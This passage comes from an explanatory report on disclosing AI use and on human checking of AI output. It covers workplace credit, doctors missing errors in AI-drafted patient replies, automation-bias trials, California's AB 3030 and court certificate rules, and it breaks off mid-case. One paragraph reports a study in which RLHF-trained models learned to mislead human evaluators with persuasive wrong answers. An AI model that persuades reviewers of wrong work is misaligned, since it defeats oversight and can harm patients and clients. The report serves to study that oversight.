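Entrepreneur's *Did AI Help With the Work?*, which draws on Business Insider reporting, describes two workers whose experiences suggest that disclosure can also shift credit to the tool. Deepak, who works in IT at a large technology company, told his managers that AI coding agents were doing his routine work. He said they then began crediting AI with everything he did well, and his promotion was delayed. Aubrey, a healthcare analyst, used the chatbot Claude for a small part of a project she had spent more than a year on. Her manager wanted her to give Claude more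 credit than it deserved, and told senior leaders during her presentation that she had built the project in a minute with AI. She later received a poor review. Both accounts give only the worker's side, and Aubrey's problems came more from her manager's exaggeration than from her own disclosure.

The Entrepreneur article says that many workers now hide how they use AI, but gives no figure. Schilke and Reimann support a similar claim with a survey from 2023, which is too old to be strong evidence about the present. GitHub's low disclosure rates don't measure how many people hide their AI use either, since some contributors have never read the disclosure rule.

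Gai and colleagues have better evidence about a different response, not using AI at all. Çıtak reports that the team surveyed 919 engineers at the same company, asking how strongly they agreed, on a 7-point scale, that a manager who knew about their AI use would think less of their coding ability. Among those who expected little or no penalty, 61% had adopted the tool, compared with 33% of those who scored above 4.

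Most engineers were not very worried, however. The average score was 1.96 for women and 1.75 for men, close to the bottom of the scale. A difference of 0.21 points seems too small to explain much of the gap in adoption between women (31%) and men (43%), and the researchers claim only that it explains part of it. People who dislike AI may also assume that their managers dislike it, in which case their own dislike, rather than fear of the penalty, would have stopped them from using the tool.

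Engineers at Microsoft scored 6.17 out of 7 for comfort with managers and colleagues knowing that they used AI to write code. They scored somewhat lower on wanting people to know. Their answers went to researchers at their own employer, which may have encouraged them to sound comfortable. Still, a disclosure rule would be much less of a burden there than in a workplace where people hide their use of AI.

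### The author's choice as an expected cost

Suppose that disclosing costs an author $P$, in reputation or pay. Hiding AI use costs nothing unless somebody finds out, which happens with probability $q$ and then costs $E$. An author who cares only about these costs will disclose when

$$P < qE$$

In an article on a University of Arizona website, Schilke and Reimann say their findings suggest that exposure damages trust more than disclosure does, so $E$ is larger than $P$. This favors disclosure only if exposure is likely enough. If exposure does twice as much damage as disclosure, disclosing loses less trust on average only when the chance of exposure is above 50%. If the chance is 5%, exposure has to be more than 20 times as damaging for disclosure to be the better choice.

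The chance that someone will discover undisclosed AI use is probably low in most software projects, since a kernel maintainer, for example, cannot prove that a contributor used a model. It also depends on the quality of the work. A lawyer who files a brief citing a nonexistent case has more or less revealed that a chatbot wrote it, while a brief that the lawyer checked and corrected looks like any other. So the people who check their work most carefully are the least likely to be exposed, and on self-interest alone they have the least reason to disclose. Careless authors have more reason to disclose, but they may not realise it, because they don't know that their work contains an invented case.

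Long-term contributors face different odds from strangers. Suppose that each piece of undisclosed AI work has a 2% chance of exposure. An author who submits one piece can nearly always get away with it, but over 50 pieces the chance of at least one exposure is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

If colleagues form their opinion at the first disclosure and then stop caring, the author pays $P$ only once. With exposure costing twice as much as disclosure, hiding then has an expected cost of about $1.3P$, and disclosing is cheaper. For the stranger with one submission, hiding costs $0.04P$. This may be one reason that disclosure rules work badly on people who send a single false bug report in the hope of a reward. (If the penalty applies afresh to every piece of work, the long-term contributor has little reason to disclose either.)

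### When a disclosure rule selects for honest authors

Many people dislike misleading others even when they would get away with it. If $h$ is what concealment would cost an author's conscience, the author discloses when

$$P < qE + h$$

When exposure is unlikely, $qE$ is smaller than $P$, and only people with a large enough $h$ disclose. The rule therefore penalises authors who are honest enough to disclose. Schilke and Reimann also warn that disclosure can penalise those who comply while encouraging others to conceal.

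In an invented example, 100 authors have used AI. Thirty always tell the truth, and 80% of them check their work properly. The other 70 do whatever carries the smaller penalty, and half of them check their work properly. The penalty is 1 unit for disclosing AI use and 3 units for being found out.

| Chance of exposure | Expected cost of hiding | Who discloses | Disclosed work properly checked | Undisclosed AI work properly checked |
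|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | The 30 honest authors | 80% | 50% |
| 40% | 1.2 | All 100 | 59% | None left |

If undisclosed AI use has a 10% chance of being exposed, disclosed AI work is better than undisclosed AI work, so a reviewer who is harder on disclosed work is harder on the better work. If the chance is 40%, everyone who uses AI discloses it. Reviewers then learn nothing about an author's honesty from a disclosure, but they can conclude from a missing one that no AI was used.

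The first result depends on honest people also being careful, which is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. If honest authors check their work no better than anyone else, disclosed and undisclosed AI work are equally good, and reviewers still penalize the authors who disclosed.

Raising the chance of exposure is difficult, but a project can change the other quantities. The wording of the rule affects $h$, because some people who would leave out an optional tag would not lie by ticking "no" on a required form. A project can also try to reduce $P$ by promising not to punish AI use, as Deno's maintainers do, although this doesn't control what reviewers privately think. Gai suggested to Canadian HR Reporter that employers remove AI labels or make them something to be proud of, arguing that forced disclosure would lead some people to lie and others to avoid AI altogether. In the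 same article, Laura McDonough of the Future Skills Centre disagreed and wanted people to keep disclosing for now.

Making the label a source of pride could create the opposite problem. If managers reward AI use, $P$ becomes negative, and authors gain by overstating how much AI helped them, much as Aubrey's manager wanted her to do. The rewards may also be uneven, since a Lean In survey found that men were nearly 30% more likely than women to be praised for using AI at work.

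Butler and colleagues raise the broader question of which facts about an author a review tool should show. A project could tell reviewers how AI contributed to a change but hide the author's name and title until they have made a decision. Reviewers would still have the information that might help them check the work, but they couldn't connect it to a particular person. In a small project, though, they would often recognise the author from the code.

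## Doctors and other experts checking confident wrong answers

A doctor reviewing an AI-drafted reply to a patient's message knows that AI wrote it, because the clinic uses a product that drafts replies, and there is no human author to think less of. Medicine therefore gives a fair idea of how well people check AI work when its use is fully disclosed. Medical researchers have also counted how many planted faults reviewers found, which several of the code experiments did not do.

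### Editing an AI's replies to patients

Many American patients write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website linked to their medical record. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians manage these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The article reports an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), who gave 20 practising primary care doctors 18 AI-generated replies to common patient messages and asked them to review and edit each one. Four replies contained significant errors. One had a typo in a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one failed to flag urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one misidentified a dangerous complication of diabetes as a stomach bug.

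In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four AI-drafted replies that contained errors. On average, they missed the errors in two thirds of these drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unchanged.

The diabetes error concerned a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis. In this condition the body has too little insulin to use sugar, so it burns fat instead, and acids build up in the blood. It can kill if untreated. It often causes vomiting and stomach pain, as a stomach infection does, but also intense thirst and frequent urination. The AI's draft gave the family generic advice about stomach viruses and did not recognise the emergency. Such advice can be accurate in itself, so a doctor checking it sentence by sentence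 might find nothing to correct. Only 5 of the 20 doctors flagged the error. With so few doctors the true rate is uncertain (the 95% interval is about 11% to 47%), but even at the top of that range, more than half would miss it.

Some doctors edited the faulty drafts but left the errors in. If at least 13 missed the error in a reply and at most nine sent that reply untouched, then at least four must have edited it without fixing the error.

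Nineteen of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. A product in real use would probably produce fewer bad drafts than the study's four in 18, so doctors may have even more reason to relax at work. But knowing that their answers affect real children may make them more careful.

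The 20 doctors knew a machine had written the drafts they were editing, but they left most of its errors in. The reported results do not show how many of these problems the same doctors would have missed when writing their own replies, so it is unclear how much of the harm the drafts caused.

### Following a wrong diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that measured the effect of wrong advice. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. For each case they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, conventional resources, or both. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unmodified. For the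 other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

Three doctors who did not know which group a participant was in marked the answers for quality of reasoning. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%; the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and in 76.1% with flawed advice.

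These averages hide the size of the effect, because half of the cases in the flawed group came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the flawed group's success rate on the other three cases was

$$2 \times 76.1\% - 90.5\% = 61.7\%$$

or nearly 29 points lower. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If wrong advice had no effect on the rest, who never looked at it, the difference among those who did look would be about 41 points.

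The trial compared bad advice with good advice, though, and had no group without AI. Some of the gap may come from good advice helping one group, rather than from bad advice leading doctors in the other to abandon a correct diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that every participant had taken the course. The trial therefore shows that training did not prevent the effect, but can't show whether training reduced it.

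A more recent experiment includes the missing comparison. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, the doctors saw an AI's running list of likely diagnoses. In the others, the same AI produced a list but the doctors didn't see it. The researchers could then compare how often doctors reached the AI's wrong diagnoses with and without seeing its list.

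Doctors agreed with the AI's mistakes 55.8% of the time when they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time when they couldn't. The 17-point difference could be chance (p = 0.09). But if the estimates are roughly right, about 70% of the agreement would have happened without the suggestion. Presumably, symptoms that mislead a language model often mislead doctors too. Planted errors are different because researchers can put them into cases that doctors would otherwise find easy.

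The AI also helped overall. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. This result needs some caution, because the doctors without AI could not look anything up, and at least one researcher is affiliated with the company that makes the tool. The tool also ran on GPT-4o, which was an old model by the time the study appeared.

Radiologists have followed wrong suggestions at much higher rates. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but very experienced readers'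 accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

The same review covers an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers that tested the opposite mistake, in which the AI fails to flag a cancer. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts. The study was small, and its test set contained far more AI errors than a reader would normally see, but it suggests that doctors take the lack of an AI prompt as a sign that nothing is wrong, much as the doctors in Biro's experiment did with a reply that never mentioned diabetes.

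In another experiment in that review, researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice but told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy to a similar extent in both groups, so labeling it as AI-generated gave doctors no obvious protection.

There is also evidence that experts can do this job well. In a randomised trial, general cardiologists assessed complex cases with the help of AMIE, a medical language model. They reported clinically significant hallucinations (details the model made up) in 6.5% of its responses, according to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. The cardiologists overseeing the model identified the hallucinations most of the time, and the combination led to fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex or a feature missing from the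 heart scan report. A cardiologist can catch that sort of error by comparing two documents. The 6.5% may also be too low, because reviewers could not count hallucinations they failed to notice.

### Why a fluent wrong answer is hard to reject

A doctor can easily check an invented detail from a scan report by reading the report, but a wrong diagnosis is usually harder to check. To be sure that a child doesn't have a stomach virus, the doctor has to reread the parent's message, consider what else could cause the symptoms, and reach a diagnosis independently, which is most of the work the AI was supposed to save. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests this may be why AI helps more with spotting things in images, where a doctor can look at the flagged area, than with open-ended diagnosis. This fits earlier findings, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, that people defer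 to a machine more often as its output gets harder to verify. Reviewers of code also accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex.

The way a language model writes also makes its wrong answers harder to catch. A detailed, well-organised explanation from a colleague is some evidence that they know the subject, because it is hard to write one without that knowledge. A language model can write one about anything, so its explanations don't provide the same evidence.

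Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how badly this misleads people. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it computes a probability for each of the four letters. The researchers took the probability of the chosen letter, as a share of the total for all four, as the model's confidence:

$$c = \frac{p_{\text{chosen}}}{p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D}$$

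Users don't see this number, only the answer and the explanation, which may sound as sure at a confidence of 0.4 as at 0.9. In experiments, 301 American adults read a model's answers with its explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants tended to overestimate the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

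Overestimating a model's accuracy is a different problem from failing to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 55 of 100 questions right, and users give every answer an 80% chance of being right. They are overconfident by 25 points and can't tell which answers to reject. If they said 55% every time instead, their confidence would be calibrated (it would match the model's accuracy on average), but they still couldn't tell which answers to reject. Steyvers and colleagues found that the model's internal confidence was better calibrated than people's confidence in its answers, and that it separated right answers from wrong ones better than people could by reading the model's explanations.

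Most participants lacked the knowledge to answer the questions themselves, so they had to judge the answers mostly by their wording. Doctors usually know more, but they may be in the same position when a question falls outside their specialty. The researchers also chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to better performance would have overestimated the accuracy of these answers even if the explanations had no effect on them. But the choice of questions can't explain the effect of length, because the researchers varied the length themselves.

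Training may be one reason that wrong answers sound so convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they approve of. If the judges can't tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one, training rewards both. Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that models trained this way learned to exploit human evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the answers were wrong.

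For comparison, they trained models on whether the answers were correct, checking answers about texts against an answer key and programs with automatic tests. The models became more accurate, but people's approval of their work rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, this training did not reward the model for improving its explanations. The explanations were unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. So the evaluators were not very good at recognising correct work either, unless it came with a good argument.

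These were small experiments on models that are now out of date, so they provide little evidence of how persuasive a 2026 model's errors are. Developers have since moved a good deal of training towards problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and code with tests, which is closer to the comparison that Wen and colleagues ran. But no automatic test exists for a reply to a worried parent, so for that kind of writing developers still depend heavily on somebody's judgement of what a good answer looks like.

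Doctors also reject good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors with access didn't score closer to that. They may have asked it the wrong questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Either way, a warning that only made them more suspicious would not have helped, and might have lowered their scores.

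### Showing the reviewer how sure to be

One remedy is to make the wording match the model's confidence. In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had models write explanations in low-, medium- and high-confidence language. When the language matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A general warning can't do this because it is the same for every answer.

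The method can't help with errors that the model is confident in. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in ten of its 90%-confidence answers wrong, and each of those wrong answers would carry a high-confidence label. A doctor who had learned to rely on the wording might be less likely to catch them. The method is also harder to apply to a drafted message than to a multiple-choice question. In the diabetes case, the model could have had high confidence in everything it wrote about stomach viruses.

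A newer trial took the confidence rating from other models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a confidence percentage and a red, amber or green light. The percentage was an average from three language models of different families.

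The doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points on those cases, though the doctors may also have become more willing to accept good recommendations. In Skitka's flight simulator experiment, by contrast, the word "Verify" made no difference. It appeared on every instruction, so unlike a light that changes colour, it didn't show people which ones to check again.

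The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The benefit might also be smaller outside the experiment. Other models can detect a deliberate error if they would have answered the case correctly. But when ChatGPT really gets a case wrong, they may get it wrong too, and then the light would be green. Testing this would require errors that ChatGPT made by itself.

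### Deciding first, and reading the reasons

Another approach is to make reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which it reduced overreliance. It seems well suited to the diabetes case, because the doctor would have to read the parent's message and choose "urgent" or "not urgent" before the draft could influence that choice.

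People who have already made up their minds are harder to mislead, but good advice may also help them less. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues) cites research on older diagnostic software, whose suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but hardly did so afterwards. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues had more encouraging results: doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or second opinion. Neither arrangement clearly beat the AI working alone.

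The main objection to having doctors work out a whole answer before they see a drafted message is time, because the draft then saves only typing. Asking them a single question about urgency first would take a few seconds and would address the two errors in Biro's experiment that were most likely to kill somebody, but not the errors in the drug name or the vaccination advice.

People often propose explanations as a safeguard, believing they let a reviewer follow the reasoning and spot errors. Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

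| What GPT-4 provided | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Agreed with right diagnosis | Agreed with wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8% | 30.4% |

(The agreement figures are for cases in which the diagnosis and its explanation were both right or both wrong. Only the 12.2-point gain is statistically significant.)

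Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify errors. The last column only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with wrong diagnoses far less often than those who saw the list, but no less often than those who saw hardly any explanation. Some of the 12.2-point gain probably arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct. It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, although this removed the cases in which the format mattered most.

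The clearest result is that radiologists agreed with the list's first entry in 80% of the cases where that entry and its justification were wrong. They did so even though the list looks like the safest format, since it reminds doctors of alternatives and resembles how they are taught to think. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options may look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. The 80% is based on few cases, because GPT-4's first entry was wrong in only seven of the 20, and there is no figure for how often unaided radiologists made the same mistakes.

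*Trusting the Tool* mentions that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, which may explain why they help in some studies and do harm in others. A quotation from the patient's record would meet that condition because the doctor can look it up, but a paragraph on why the symptoms suggest a virus would not.

A checklist could work in the same way if each item sent the doctor to something outside the draft. For a patient message, the items might be to reread what the patient wrote, name the most dangerous problem it could describe, and look up any drug or guideline the draft mentions. Those three steps would address all four errors in Biro's experiment. But doctors can easily tick a box without doing the step, and Skitka found that telling people during training to verify had no effect. A checklist would need its own trial before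 anyone relied on it.

### California's AB 3030

California requires healthcare providers to tell patients when AI wrote a clinical message, unless a doctor has reviewed it. BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare* explains that the law, AB 3030, has applied since 1 January 2025 to health facilities, clinics, doctors' offices and group practices that use generative AI to communicate clinical information to patients. Each unreviewed message must state that generative AI produced it and give clear instructions on how to reach a human. Messages without clinical information are exempt.

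According to Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024), the law requires the notice to appear prominently at the start of an email and throughout an online chat or a video. In an audio message, it must be spoken at the beginning and again at the end. This makes the notice much harder to miss than a trailer in a commit message.

Under *California AB 3030* (California Legislature, 2024), neither duty applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message, so the clinic can also leave out how to reach a human. The Medical Board of California (2024), which has jurisdiction over doctors who break the rule, listed this exemption among the bill's amendments and described it as covering written communications.

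There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A doctor who reads a message and sends it under their own name takes responsibility for it, as a kernel developer does by signing off a patch. If every message containing AI text carried a notice, patients would soon stop reading the notices. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have a person check each draft. Without it, they would have to print the same notice whether or not a doctor had read the message, and some might skip the check to save the doctor's time.

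But the exemption applies once a clinician has read the message, even if the clinician missed an error that could harm the patient. In Biro's experiment, doctors missed the errors most of the time. If those messages had gone to real patients in California, 15 of the 20 doctors would have sent the family of a child with ketoacidosis advice about stomach viruses, without an AI notice, because a doctor had reviewed it.

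Suppose a clinic's AI drafts 1,000 clinical messages, 5% contain a serious error, and doctors miss two thirds of those errors, as in the experiment. Review then reduces the number of seriously wrong messages from 50 to about 33, which is a worthwhile improvement, but the remaining 33 look to patients like the doctor's own work. A law firm writing on LexBlog also warns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and advises clinics to make sure review does not become a rubber stamp.

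Patients are reviewers too, and they may know things the doctor doesn't, such as that a child has been drinking water all night. If parents are told that a computer wrote the message and given a number to call, they may be more likely to mention this or to ask whether a doctor has considered the symptoms. None of these trials tested that. People trusted colleagues less after those colleagues disclosed using AI, so the notice might equally make patients distrust good advice and ignore a correct instruction to go to hospital.

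Clinics could test their own review by occasionally putting a faulty draft into a doctor's queue, recording whether the doctor caught it, and stopping it before it reached the patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes a less intrusive step, studying whether the rate at which clinicians disagree with or override an AI works as a safety indicator. For drafted messages, a simple count of edits would be misleading, because doctors in Biro's experiment edited faulty replies without correcting the errors.

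## Court filings with certificates of AI use

A court filing goes to opposing lawyers, whose job includes looking for its weaknesses, and then to a judge. Patients, by contrast, may be unable to recognise a fault in a message from their doctor, and research papers and consulting reports, in which language models also invent references, seldom have an opponent who gains from exposing the errors. Courts should therefore be good at catching confident mistakes even without disclosure, but since 2023 many judges have required lawyers to state whether they used AI or to certify that somebody checked its output.

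### The duty to check before signing

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already required American lawyers to check what they filed. A lawyer who signs or files a paper certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its factual claims have evidence behind them and its legal arguments have a basis in law. The rule applies no matter who or what drafted the text. A judge can fine a lawyer who breaks it or make them pay the other side's costs.

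Many judges began to doubt that this was enough after *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against the Colombian airline over an injury on an international flight. The lawyer Steven Schwartz had started the case in state court. When it moved to a federal court where he could not practise, a colleague signed the filings, but Schwartz kept writing them. He used ChatGPT for research, and one brief cited six cases that did not exist, as Legal Dive reported.

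Avianca's lawyers questioned the cases, and the judge ordered Schwartz's side to produce them. The law firm Reed Smith described what followed in an article included in public comments to the Fifth Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The lawyers on Schwartz's side stood by the invented cases and admitted the truth only when they faced sanctions. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them notify every judge the brief had falsely named as the author of an opinion.

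Rule 11 covered everything that went wrong here. The colleague's signature certified a reasonable inquiry that nobody had made, and a lawyer who signs that certification without checking can sign a certificate of AI use the same way. But Rule 11 does not mention chatbots, and in early 2023 a lawyer could plausibly have been unaware that chatbots invent cases.

### What the certificates require

Judge Brantley Starr of Dallas posted his order before the judge in New York had decided whether to punish Schwartz. The original version, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*, required lawyers to attest either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human had checked any AI-drafted text using printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Starr explained that the programs make up quotations and citations and, unlike lawyers,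 have sworn no oath.

Starr later changed this to a promise that lawyers make once, when they join a case. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas's *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements* requires them to certify that either no filing will contain AI drafting or a human will check any that does. Every lawyer signs the same statement, so Starr cannot tell from it whether a particular brief involved AI.

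A rule the Fifth Circuit proposed in November 2023 would have required lawyers to certify whether they had used generative AI to draft a filing. The form in the court's *Notice of Proposed Amendment to 5th Cir. R. 32.3* had two boxes. Lawyers would tick one if they had used no generative AI in drafting, and the other if they had used it and a human had reviewed and approved all the generated text, including citations and legal analysis. If the certification was false, the court could strike the document and punish the signer. At least 14 federal trial courts already had some kind of AI rule, according to LawSites' *In First for a U.S. Appeals Court, 5th U.S. Circuit Court Considers* (2023), but no federal appeals court seems to have considered one before.

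Starr's own court, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, adopted a different rule for all its judges. Since September 2024, its *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024) has required any brief prepared using generative AI to disclose that on the first page. Anyone who files a brief without the disclosure certifies that they used none, so omitting it after using generative AI is a false statement to the court. Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024) reports a ruling that the order does not cover complaints, the documents that start lawsuits.

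The Federal Court of Canada first required a declaration of AI use in December 2023. Its current notice, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), applies when AI's role "resembles that of a co-author", but not when AI only suggested changes that a person then made by hand. The declaration goes in the first paragraph and can identify the passages it covers. The court's sample declaration names paragraphs 20 to 30, which would tell an opponent which citations to check first.

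| Design | Reveals whether AI was used | Certifies a human check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Starr's current form | No | Yes, in advance |
| Fifth Circuit's proposal | Yes, for the whole document | Yes, if AI was used |
| Northern District of Texas | Yes, for the whole brief | No |
| Federal Court of Canada | Yes, by paragraph if the filer chooses | No |

A 2025 standing order from the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia is more demanding. It requires filers to name the tool and certify under penalty of perjury that they independently reviewed the document. It applies to AI used "in any capacity", which seems to include grammar checkers.

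Most courts that address AI have been less strict. In a tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray, 479 entries suggested caution in late 2025, 190 required disclosure or verification, and 5 prohibited AI. (The tracker counts entries, and one court can have several.)

### Why the Fifth Circuit dropped its rule

The Fifth Circuit asked for comments on its proposed rule and then decided not to adopt it. Its short *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* reminds lawyers that existing rules already make them responsible for accuracy and warns that "I used AI" will not excuse an offence. (The notice appears to cite the wrong rule, since it refers lawyers to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 6, which covers bankruptcy appeals.) The notice does not explain the decision further, but Bloomberg Government reported that lawyers had largely resisted the proposal, with some saying that it duplicated their existing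 duties.

Joshua Cottle, a lawyer in San Antonio, made that argument in a few sentences of his own and attached a longer version he had produced with ChatGPT and edited. Carolyn Elefant, who practises near Washington, pointed out that people invented citations long before chatbots. She quoted a 1972 Supreme Court opinion about a prisoner who wrote legal papers for others and supported them with invented cases such as *Aesop v. Fables* and *Dogood v. The Planet Earth*. Other prisoners believed the cases were real and began citing them too.

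Andrew Gould, an appellate lawyer, worried that a judge might read his brief more sceptically if he ticked the second box, even if he had used AI responsibly. He had never drafted a brief with AI, but he had begun trying an AI search function in Westlaw, a legal database, and could not tell whether that counted or whether he should tick the box to be safe. He suggested replacing the two boxes with one statement that a human had reviewed any AI text "to the extent" there was any. This would avoid the penalty because lawyers would no longer disclose whether they had used AI, much as under Starr's current form.

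Elefant similarly could not find out whether the ordinary search feature she had used for her comments contained generative AI. She also feared that courts would start by asking about tools and later ask for lawyers' prompts, which reveal confidential strategy. The Texas Lawbook published a further objection, that the certificate would invite disputes over who had used AI and distract lawyers from the case itself.

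Some lawyers considered the proposal too weak. Gary Sasso runs Carlton Fields, a law firm that had banned generative AI from its legal work. He imagined a lawyer who had ChatGPT write an entire brief and then had a junior colleague confirm that the cited cases existed and that the brief described them accurately. The lawyer could honestly tick the box, although nobody had looked for cases that ChatGPT left out. An opponent or a clerk would also have more trouble spotting an omitted case than an invented one, because there would be no false citation to look up.

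Federal trial judge Xavier Rodriguez and Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo proposed that lawyers certify the accuracy of all citations and legal analysis, whatever tools they used. This avoids both the penalty and the problem of defining AI. One American state has since taken a similar approach. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, a 2026 change to the state's court rules requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

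### Declarations at the Federal Court of Canada

Canada's Federal Court offers the best test of whether people will disclose AI use when a court orders them to, and almost nobody has. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) reported that the court had received two declarations of AI use in ten months, in a year when it expected 24,000 cases. Paul Crampton, then the court's chief justice, later said that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 had included one, according to CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. The Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) put the total at four or five as of the last check before May 2025.

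Four declarations in 28,000 filings is one in 7,000. At conferences, more than half the room raised their hands when asked who used AI, but some of those lawyers probably used it only for tasks that the notice exempts, so the share of filings that needed a declaration may be much lower. Suppose that just 10% of filings contained AI-generated text. Lawyers would then have declared only four of 2,800, or one in 700, and a judge could learn almost nothing from a missing declaration.

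Crampton thought that people were not using AI, did not know about the notice, or were deliberately ignoring it. The notice is also hard to apply. In a video explaining it, Justice Alan Diner said that a lawyer who asks generative AI for the leading cases must declare this, even after confirming that every case is real. He also said that using legal research software does not have to be declared, but much of that software now contains generative AI. In May 2025, patent and trademark lawyers were still asking the court when they had to declare AI use.

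The court promises that a declaration of AI use will not by itself count against anyone. It first ordered a lawyer to pay for omitting one in 2025, in the immigration case *Hussein v Canada*. Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators* describes the case. The court could not find several of the authorities in the applicant's papers, and it had to issue several directions before his lawyer admitted using Visto.ai, a research tool for immigration law. Two of the cases did not exist, and a third did not support the point it was cited for. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $100.

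*CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers* (Schmitz, 2025) quotes Crampton threatening larger amounts and even contempt proceedings. He has reason to, since $100 is probably less than a lawyer's hourly rate. Even a larger penalty would mostly affect lawyers whose filings contain visible mistakes, since careful ones are unlikely to be exposed.

### Eleven invented quotations in Dallas

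In *Wilson v. KIPP Texas* (October 2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas describes a lawyer who ignored a disclosure rule and used AI text that was wrong. Joy Wilson had sued KIPP Texas, which runs schools, and wanted to show that her old job resembled a new one there. KIPP asked for judgment without a trial, and to oppose the request, Wilson's lawyer had ChatGPT compare the two job descriptions.

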